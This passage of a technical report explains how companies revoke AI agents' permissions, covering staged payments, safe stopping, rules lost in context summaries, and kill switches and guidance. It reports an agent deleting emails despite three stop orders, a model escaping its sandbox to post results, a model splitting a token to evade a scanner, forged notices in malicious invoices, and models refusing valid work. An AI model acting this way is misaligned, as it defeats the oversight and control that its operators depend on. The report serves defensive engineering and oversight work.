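The $1,500 payment is different because it passed its commit point at 14:29. It was proper at the time, so the revocation alone is no reason to reverse it. If the manager revoked the grant because she suspects the supplier, the company can ask the bank to recall the payment. The bank hasn't settled the payment yet, so it may agree, but the company can no longer make that decision itself.

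If the recall fails, the company can still compensate for the payment with an offsetting action, such as a credit against the next invoice. Khan describes two systems that automate this for agents. Atomix delays the effects it can hold back and compensates for the others if the task fails. SagaLLM uses sagas, an older database technique in which each step of a long job has its own offsetting step. For an order, a refund would offset a charge. Some actions have no adequate offset. The company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have read it.

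Some payments commit in two steps. With a card, the seller first obtains an authorization, which sets the money aside, and later captures the money. A gate can block the capture, but the authorization stays in place until it expires or somebody cancels it.

The purchasing agent lost its payment permission at 14:30, so it can't make any of these corrections. The company should give them to a person, or to a separate program that can only reverse payments on a fixed list. That program should send its refunds through the gate too, so that a retry doesn't refund the same payment twice.

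### Stopping at once or reaching a safe state

Refusing an invoice payment leaves the company safe, because the invoice remains unpaid. Some other jobs do damage if they stop halfway.

Suppose another of the company's agents is moving 10,000 supplier records from an old database to a new one, in 20 batches of 500 that take 20 seconds each. After each batch, the agent updates a directory that the payments program uses to find which database holds each supplier's record. The agent's owner revokes its permission when it has completed 12 batches and moved 200 records of the thirteenth.

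| Response | Extra time | State of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | None | The directory is wrong for 200 suppliers |
| Finish the batch | 12 seconds | 6,500 records are in the new database, and the directory is correct |
| Finish the migration | About two and a half minutes | All the records are in the new database |
| Move everything back | About four minutes | All the records are in the old database |

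If the agent stops immediately, the payments program will look for 200 suppliers in the wrong database. Finishing the batch is the best choice for a routine revocation, such as when a project has a new owner. It takes 12 seconds here and never more than 20, and another program can continue the migration later. Completing the whole migration would keep the agent working for much longer without making the records any safer.

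If somebody has hijacked the agent, however, the owner should stop it immediately, because it may be altering the suppliers' bank details in each record it copies. The owner should also suspend payments to the suppliers in the unfinished batch and have an engineer or a trusted program repair the directory.

Allowing an agent to reach a safe state lengthens the exposure window. If F is the longest time it needs to get there, the bound from the company's checks becomes

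exposure window ≤ D + A + F

Adding 20 seconds for a batch to the 50 seconds calculated earlier for D + A gives 70 seconds. The owner can avoid the extension by revoking the old grant immediately and issuing a new one that covers only the current batch and expires after 20 seconds. The record then contains a separate decision to let the agent finish. In either case, the agent must not choose its own stopping points, because it could then postpone the stop indefinitely.

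Khan compares his gate to safety systems for industrial machines, which must either work correctly or fail into a predictable safe state. For a payment, the safe state is refusal. But if the migration submitted each record to the gate separately, a cancellation would make the gate refuse record 6,201 and leave the batch unfinished, because, as Khan acknowledges, the gate doesn't turn several steps into one indivisible action. The engineers can avoid this by submitting each batch as a single effect with its own key. After a cancellation, the gate then lets the current batch finish and refuses the next one.

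## Old permissions in the agent's context, memory and tool list

When the manager revokes the grant at 14:30, the company's checks start refusing the purchasing agent's payments, but the text the model works from stays the same. The agent may spend the rest of the afternoon proposing payments that fail.

At 14:31 the old permission could survive in five places:

| Place | What it contains | How long it lasts |
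|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000" | Until the task ends or a program summarises the conversation |
| Conversation | The approval at 13:50 for a $6,000 payment | The same |
| Tool results | A $9,000 payment that succeeded at 11:00 | The same |
| Tool list | A description of the payment tool | Until the program around the model supplies a new list |
| Saved notes | "Limit: $10,000 per invoice" | Until somebody corrects them, perhaps after a replacement agent has inherited them |

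Researchers have paid little attention to leftover permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with authority. It describes privilege drift, a failure in which a permission granted for one purpose gradually comes to cover another. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid this because their permissions reset.

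### Blocking, removing and informing

The company can block the payment at an enforcement point, remove the payment tool from the model's tool list, or tell the model that the rule has changed. It can do any one of these without the other two.

When a company revokes an agent's permission to make payments, only blocking the payments reliably stops them. If the company just removes the payment tool from the agent's list, the agent can still try to call it because it appeared earlier in the conversation, or write a script that contacts the payment service directly. An agent that has been told about the change may also ignore it. But if the company only blocks payments, the agent keeps making plans that rely on a permission it no longer has, and might promise a supplier that the money will arrive today.

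After the 14:00 change, the agent can still pay invoices of up to $2,000, so the payment tool should stay in the tool list with the new maximum in its description. After the 14:30 change, the tool should no longer be in the list.

### PORTICO

PORTICO, a system for coding agents described in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), combines blocking and removing. Coding agents often keep access to a file for a whole task even if they need it for only one step. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and withdraws that access when the step ends.

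It works from a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end each temporary grant. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
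2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues a temporary grant. On its next turn, the model sees a handle for reading the file and another for writing to it.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO ends the grant and removes both handles from the model's options.
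6. The agent tries to use an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

Like the token handles described earlier, a PORTICO handle such as `g0001:r1` doesn't contain a permission. PORTICO looks up the task, the file, the type of access and the epoch on its own side, and rejects any handle whose grant has ended. The model may still have the handle and the file name, but it can't use either to open the file.

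The model also can't decide when a grant ends. Passing tests count only if PORTICO's monitor ran them, and the model's claim that the subtask is complete has no effect. The agent needs a new trusted event, such as a person's approval, to regain access. The purchasing company could use the same method to issue a payment handle for one invoice and close it when the payment service confirms the result.

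Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. In ten runs, both systems completed the task within its permitted scope. When the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system permitted them all. In six scripted cases, the agent attempted a forbidden write through an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six writes, and the other system carried them out.

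These outcomes follow from the two designs, so the tests confirm that PORTICO works as specified but don't measure how often agents would try to reuse old access. The tests were also small and controlled. Most of the study used one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples.

It is less clear whether removing an option makes the model stop trying to use it. Another version of the system applied the same checks but kept showing the model a wide range of options. Over 20 runs, that version blocked 84 forbidden proposals and PORTICO blocked 67. In a smaller test, it blocked 39 and PORTICO blocked 48. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in these tests, because the checks blocked the proposals.

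Ending access early can also prevent agents from finishing their tasks. In 42 runs on real code repositories, agents completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Agents failed when a contract closed a grant too soon or provided no way to renew it, or when the model didn't request a new one.

### How a summary loses a restriction

PORTICO leaves the conversation unchanged, but other software rewrites it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the program around the model usually requests a summary and continues from it, which is called compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction cuts the text by 90 to 99 per cent, and the model selects what to keep. The summary tends to include the goal and the progress so far, because the agent needs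 them to continue, but it can easily omit an instruction not to do something.

This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, in February 2026. She asked an agent running on OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and the agent lost her instruction. Willison describes screenshots in which she ordered the agent to stop three times within three minutes while it carried on. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

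Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. The diagnosis is Yue's own, but a later experiment makes it plausible.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it, and a reminder can't replace a block that prevents the agent from deleting emails.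 The experiment used only one model, gpt-oss-120b.

In wider tests, the summarising methods kept 17 per cent of such constraints on average. Calling a constraint important helped, but the best result among the wordings compared was only 38 per cent.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models follow company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but they broke it in 30 per cent of episodes after the context was summarised once. For a rule against purchases above $100, which resembles the purchasing agent's limit, violations rose by 43 percentage points. To check the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one model. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of episodes when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back.

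The place where the rule appeared also mattered. In a test of three models, violations rose by the following amounts after compaction:

| Where the rule appeared | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | None |
| User's instruction | 50 percentage points |
| Memory entry | 45 percentage points |
| Tool result | 33 percentage points |

The system message contains the operator's standing instructions, and the software in this test preserved it while summarising the rest of the context. Chen used very short summaries, which lose more rules. When he varied the length, 300-word summaries kept 88 per cent of the rules and 15-word summaries kept 23 per cent.

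Stronger models on longer tasks lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. But more frequent compaction did not measurably lower the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so an owner who looked only at the finished work would have no reason to suspect that a rule was missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

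OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that its models were also worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It says that training them for this helped, but it gives no figures and doesn't attribute the problem to compaction.

### Keeping the current rule in view

Suppose the company tells the purchasing agent about the $2,000 limit at 14:00 and a program summarises the conversation at 14:15. The summary might omit the new limit, and the agent's notes would still list the old one.

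Wang and colleagues keep constraints in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into the list, which the program attaches to every summary. This preserved more than 90 per cent of constraints. Chen put the rule back after each summary, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in his main tests.

However, a list that only grows would eventually contain both the $10,000 limit and the $2,000 one. For permissions, the program can avoid this by fetching the current limit from the policy service after each summary and writing it into the system message. The company already has the limit in structured form, so the program doesn't need a model to search old messages for it.

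### Correcting saved notes

Notes that an agent carries between tasks can overstate a permission that nobody has changed. Suppose the manager approves one payment of $6,000 to supplier 310, valid until 14:15. A program that condenses the agent's notes might reduce this to "supplier 310 is approved for $6,000". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which condensing memories dropped the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

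The same paper cites tests of agents whose memory only adds entries. After earlier facts were reversed, these agents performed worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

Correcting an agent's notes by hand is unreliable. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and afterwards she wondered whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

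The purchasing agent's notes should therefore contain no limits or approvals. They can refer to grant G-118 instead, and the program can look up the grant's status each time it loads the notes. A replacement agent that inherits the notes at 15:00 would then learn that the grant has ended. The full history belongs in the company's record of grants, especially since models lost parts of such a record when Choi and colleagues asked them to maintain one.

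### Whether models act on a notice

The best evidence comes from Santos-Grueiro's tests of commit-time authorization, described earlier, in which a notice was less effective with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B than with the other three models.

Timing explains part of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B completed 15 tasks without authority despite a notice. In 12 of them, it had requested the change in the same message as the preparation for it, so the notice arrived too late. A program can prevent this by letting the model propose only one consequential action per turn.

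Without a notice, models often missed changes that they could have found by reading. Each model had 14 tasks in which reading could have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed eight of them without authority and Sonnet completed nine.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the model received a record marked valid or invalid and had to decide whether to proceed.

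| Model | Proceeded with invalid records | Proceeded with valid records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every valid record because it required another check, which the test did not allow. In normal use, an agent could make that check. Even so, the results suggest that a notice should specify what the agent may still do.

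### Delivering the change

For the revocation at 14:30, the company should proceed in this order:

1. Block payments at every enforcement point.
2. Remove the payment tool from the list before the model's next turn.
3. Correct the saved notes and any permission stated in the system message.
4. Send the model a notice.

Blocking comes before the notice because a hijacked agent could use an early warning to make a last payment. If the manager suspects a hijacking, she should stop the agent and skip the notice.

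A model receives web pages, emails and instructions as text, so a malicious invoice could include a forged notice such as "your limit is now $50,000". The program therefore has to verify that a notice came from the company's policy service, for example by checking its signature, and should put it in the system message, where outside text can't go. If enforcement works, a forged increase would lead only to refused payments, but a forged restriction could still persuade the agent to stop legitimate work.

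For the earlier change at 14:00, the notice might read:

> The limit for each invoice has been $2,000 since 14:00 today. This replaces the $10,000 limit and applies to payments approved earlier. You may still pay invoices within the limit. Send larger ones to the purchasing manager.

The program should also remove the old limit from the standing instructions, because a model may follow the wrong one when two instructions conflict. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them there.

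An agent partway through a long task must also work out which of its plans depend on the old rule. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes recording these dependencies in a graph. If a user changes the instructions for one of two passengers, the system invalidates the flight chosen for that passenger and keeps the other booking. The purchasing agent could similarly drop its plan to pay $6,000 and keep its plans to pay smaller invoices.

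### What a refusal should explain

Suppose the agent misses the notice and proposes a $4,000 payment at 14:05. The enforcement point could reply in several ways:

| Reply | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Denied." | It reveals nothing about the policy | The agent can't tell whether to retry, wait or ask someone |
| "Denied: over the spending limit. Do not retry. Ask the purchasing manager." | The agent knows what to do next | The agent may keep proposing amounts that are too high |
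| "Denied: policy version 8 lowered the limit from $10,000 to $2,000 at 14:00. Do not retry. Ask the purchasing manager." | The agent can correct its plan | Anyone who has hijacked the agent learns which amounts will pass |

The most detailed reply is best here because the agent needs to know the limit to do its job. The agent could split the invoice into two payments of $2,000 to get around the limit, but hiding the number would do little to prevent this, since the agent could work it out from which payments succeed. The policy should instead apply the limit to the total paid for each invoice.

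A refusal based on a fraud rule, however, should not reveal the rule. If the company holds payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week, a thief who learns this can wait eight days. The agent should learn only that the payment needs a person's review, and the decision record can contain the exact rule. PORTICO takes a middle course and gives a general category of reason.

Naming a permitted alternative seems to help, as it did with the coding agents described earlier that switched to a test system. In Santos-Grueiro's service tests, each model had 42 runs in which it could still complete the task properly after the change. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 30 of them and Sonnet in 16, so a refusal often leaves permitted work unfinished.

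A clear explanation won't stop every retry. OpenAI reports that a scanner blocked one of its models for using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session. The purchasing company could start with a simpler rule that pauses the agent and alerts the manager after three refusals for the same invoice, even if the agent changes the amount or the tool each time.

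## How to establish that a revocation has taken effect

By 15:21 the purchasing manager knows that the authorization server has accepted her revocation, the agent's access token has expired and the agent's program has exited. Even so, the export could still run at 02:00.

Each fact covers only part of the agent's authority, and none accounts for work the agent has already passed to other systems. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that revoking a grant blocks a retry but does not show whether the service completed the original request.

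Collecting a report from every system is not enough either. Suppose the scheduler passes the export job to a worker on another server. The scheduler reports that it has no jobs left, and the worker reports the same because it hasn't received the job yet. Both reports are correct, but the job is still in transit.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that closes this gap. It aims to reach a state they call root-scoped authorization quiescence, where a root is a source of authority. A root is quiescent when no registered service will accept another action that relies on the withdrawn authority, and every such action accepted earlier is accounted for. The purchasing company could treat the manager's grant to the agent as a root with its own epoch, so that revoking it would not affect her other grants.

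1. **Raise the epoch.** In one transaction, a central ledger retires the old epoch and fixes three lists: the services involved, the channels between them, and the messages already sent under the old epoch.
2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any authority under the old epoch. Existing work can still act.
3. **Find the dependent work.** Each task, credential or queue entry names the source of authority it actually relied on. Having another possible source doesn't exempt it.
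4. **Install the fences.** Every service that can carry out a protected action starts rejecting the old epoch. If it accepted an action before its fence was in place, it issues a receipt for that action.
5. **Account for each item.** Every piece of dependent work must have ended, expired, been fenced off, passed its commit point before the fence, or moved to another sufficient grant. A move may not change what remains to be done.
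6. **Combine signed reports.** Each service signs a report on its part, and a verifier checks that all the reports concern the same revocation and together cover the whole list.

The fourth step doesn't require the services' clocks to agree. Each service only has to know the order of events in its own log:

last action accepted under the old epoch < fence

For messages, the verifier checks that

messages sent = messages on the fixed list = messages with a final outcome

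The verifier compares the identifiers of individual messages rather than totals, because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out in a total. The export job in transit would appear on the list without an outcome, so the verifier could not overlook the job.

Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, once the verifier declares a root quiescent, no service will accept another action under the old authority. Such an action would have to come from a new grant, existing work or a message that was unaccounted for. By then the issuer has stopped making new grants, the fence rejects actions from existing work, and every message sent under the old epoch has an outcome.

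### Finished, not finished or cannot be determined

The verifier gives one of three answers:

- **Finished:** all the evidence is present and consistent.
- **Not finished:** the evidence identifies something that can still act, such as a queue entry that no fence covers.
- **Cannot be determined:** the verifier has found nothing live, but a report is missing, out of date or in conflict with another.

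If there is a known problem, the answer is "not finished", even if half the reports have yet to arrive. Neither of the other answers ever becomes "finished" just because time has passed.

The third answer is unavoidable with some services. Suppose an outside service can't list its pending work, reject an old epoch, set an enforced expiry or issue a final receipt. It may have no work left, or it may have a delayed job that will use the old authority tomorrow, and the company would observe the same thing today either way. A verifier can't rule out the delayed job, so it can't safely report "finished" even when no work is left. The company should find out which of its services are like this before it lets an agent use them.

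### Closing the purchasing agent's authority

The table lists what remains after the manager's order at 14:30 and the evidence that would close each item. It includes the outside accounting firm that the sub-agent gave access to.

| Remaining item | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|
| Grant G-118 | Revocation entry R-31, and the issuer's confirmation that it refuses new grants and tokens under the old epoch |
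| Answers saved by enforcement points | A report from each enforcement point that its fence is in place |
| Access token issued at 14:20 | The payment service's report that it rejects the old epoch, or expiry at 15:20 plus the clock error |
| Refresh token, and sessions created from the access token | A complete list from the authorization server and each service, with every entry ended |
| Approval for the $6,000 payment | The refusal at 14:10, and an entry ending the approval |
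| The $1,500 payment | A receipt showing that the payment passed its commit point before the fence |
| Reconciliation for the manager | A final status of "stopped", or a receipt moving the task to the audit team's grant |
| Reconciliation for the audit team | Records showing that it relied on the audit team's grant |
| Access given to the accounting firm's agent | The firm's signed report that it rejects the old epoch |
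| Export due at 02:00 | The scheduler's record of the deletion, and the worker's report that its fence is in place |
| Messages between these systems | One final outcome for each message on the list |

At 14:31 the export is still in the queue and the worker has no fence, so the answer is "not finished". Suppose that by 14:40 an administrator has deleted the entry and every system except the accounting firm's has reported, so the answer is now "cannot be determined". When the firm's report arrives at 15:05, the answer becomes "finished". If the payment service could not install a fence, the manager would have to wait for the token to expire at 15:20.

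"Finished" can apply here even if the bank hasn't settled the $1,500 or the sub-agent is busy with the audit team's work. The answer doesn't cover account data that the agents have already read. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a source blocks further reads, but stored copies need separate controls on how an agent uses or releases them.

### What the tests establish

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all gave the expected result. Seven of these are the runs described earlier, in which only a fence at the receiving service stopped an action that was already scheduled.

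The other cases tested the accounting. In one, a service accepted one action before the revocation and another after it but before the service's fence was in place, and the verifier required a receipt for each. In another, shared work moved to a second root and continued under that root's current epoch. Overall, six cases ended as finished, three as not finished and two as undetermined. The remaining six had no such verdict because they tested the cancellation baseline or the rejection of invalid requests.

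A second program, which shared no code with the first, checked the records of all 17 cases and got the same results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the revocation, and recalculated the hashes so they would still match. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

These tests show that the software follows its own rules. The same researchers wrote the protocol, the cases, the expected results and the checker. The tests ran locally and involved no payment, cloud service or outside provider, so they provide no evidence that a real bank or scheduler could supply the required reports. The proof also assumes that the list of services and channels is complete. If a developer has pasted a bank key into a script that nobody registered, the verifier can return "finished" while the script continues to pay suppliers.

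*From Revocation to Closure* (Lee, 2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, describes a scheme for checking evidence about a retired agent. According to Zhu and Wang, the scheme sorts the evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks it against a specification of what counts as closed, but doesn't carry out the shutdown. Zhu and Wang's protocol retires the epoch, installs the fences and collects the reports, which a checker like Lee's could then examine. A company that can't change its services could still use such a checker, but it would probably have to leave many items undetermined.

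### Building the inventory

A company cannot prove that it has revoked a credential it hasn't listed, so it needs the list before anything goes wrong. Saul (2026), who leads the incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud, advises organisations to catalogue API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens, the roles that programs run under, and the trust arrangements between services. He also recommends working out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

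Recent activity can reveal connections missing from the list. In IT Brew's article on retiring agents, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix suggests auditing an agent's last 60 days. That should find daily and monthly jobs but could miss a quarterly one, so the company running the agent should also search its schedulers. The logs of the services the agent uses are a better source than the agent's own logs, because they also record calls made with a copy of the agent's credential.

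Advice conflicts on what to delete afterwards. Bourgault would deactivate the agent and archive its prompts and settings, while Will Pocknell of Insight describes removing almost every trace of the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to shut down an agent's processes, decommission its memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. The purchasing company can remove the agent's working files, but it should first copy the agent's logs to a separate archive, because without them nobody could later show when the last payment under the old grant went out.

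### Requests that should now fail

The most direct test of a revocation is to try to use the old permission. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing agents, says to check that the retired agent makes no successful calls, that revoked credentials fail authentication whenever somebody tries them, and that no calls arrive by undocumented routes. An absence of calls alone proves little, because the agent might have had nothing to do.

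The purchasing company could use a payment of one cent to its own account. For the result to mean anything, the test needs three precautions:

- The same request should succeed before the revocation. Otherwise it might fail afterwards because of a typing error.
- A similar request under a valid grant should succeed at the same time. Otherwise an outage could look like a successful revocation.
- The decision record should give the revoked grant as the reason for the refusal. A spending limit or a network fault might also have stopped the payment.

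The company should repeat the test with every credential and send it to each server directly, because a request sent to a random server could miss one that still has the old policy.

A refused test request shows only that the route it took is blocked, and it can't reveal a job scheduled for 02:00. Test requests therefore complement the inventory and the signed reports. Of these methods, only test requests work on a service whose operator provides no report.

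### Four times to measure

A rehearsal with a test agent can show how long each stage of a revocation takes. For example, the agent could make one harmless request a second under its old grant until a service refuses one.

| Time | Measured from | Measured to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first unwanted action | The alert | 6 minutes |
| Decision | The alert | The order to revoke | 5 minutes |
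| Delivery | The order to revoke | The slowest service's report that its fence is in place | 41 seconds |
| Last effect | The order to revoke | The last action accepted under the old grant | 38 seconds |

Detection and decision take up nearly all of the total of about 12 minutes here, as they did in OpenAI's September incident. The last two times are also worth comparing, because if the last effect came after the slowest fence, the agent would have found a route that no fence covers.

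The 38 seconds come from one rehearsal and are not a maximum, since the timing of an update could have made the delay shorter or longer than usual. The company should keep using the 50 seconds it calculated from its settings as the bound on its own checks, and treat any longer measurement as proof that the calculation left something out.

The time a revocation reaches each outside party needs to be recorded separately, because an agent's apparent authority can continue after its permission is revoked. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this apparent authority lasts until a supplier dealing with the agent in good faith has notice of the revocation. The paper proposes that each business partner's software acknowledge the revocation, and that a shared log record when the owner made it, when it reached each partner and which requests the partners then refused. The parties can agree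 by contract who bears any loss that arises between the revocation and the notice. The purchasing company could do much of this now by notifying its suppliers through an agreed address and keeping their acknowledgements.

### What commercial stop products cover

In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, its platform for monitoring agents within an organisation. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, which draws on CrowdStrike's press release, security staff can use it to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the organisation's network.

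The second function is needed because a program that restarts failed agents could otherwise undo the first within seconds. But the list omits withdrawing a credential and clearing another organisation's queue. If the manager used such a switch at 14:31, the purchasing agent would stay stopped, but a copy of its token outside the company's network could still work and the export could still run at 02:00.

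Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga has its own services to sell, but OpenAI's September incident supports his point about timing, because more than two hours passed between the alert and the stop.

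IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* mentions Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September, which works at the hardware level to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. The article also discusses whether the vendor or the customer should be able to use the kill switch when an agent is part of purchased software. The purchasing company should settle this in the contract, because a vendor may not know that a sub-agent also works for the audit team.

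Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, quoted in the same article, thinks a universal switch is nearly impossible to build and advises companies to control their own agents. Before buying a product to help with that, the company could ask the vendor which of the remaining items in its table the product closes, how quickly, and what record it leaves.

### What law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act has stopping and logging requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to each keep the logs they control for at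 least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The stopping duty concerns halting the system, not withdrawing its grants, so a system could apparently satisfy it while a job it had queued elsewhere was still waiting to run.

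The United States has no equivalent duty so far. A bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to halt those systems, according to IT Brew.

American agencies have issued voluntary guidance instead. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy such agents can use it too.

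The practices relevant to revocation include mapping and restricting the ways an agent's code could relaunch itself or reopen access later, building mechanisms to block or terminate agents rapidly, and holding drills. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. They should also preserve as much of the agent's environment as an investigation needs and, before restarting agents, check that the monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

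The guide defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. It counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the hijacking of the purchasing agent by a malicious invoice would fall outside the definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Mitiga's chief operating officer objects to this and points out that the guide's monitoring list covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not identities, OAuth grants or API tokens. This omission matters for revocation because a revoked token that still works would show up first in identity and token records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guide does refer to a separate report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens.

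The TechRadar article also gives reasons to keep logs for a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. In a case like Google's, a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the first month's evidence, while the EU's six-month minimum would have preserved it.

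According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST's report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 attendees lists credential revocation, and containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, among the areas that need more work. Participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, develop guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, and examine how logging should change to support investigations.
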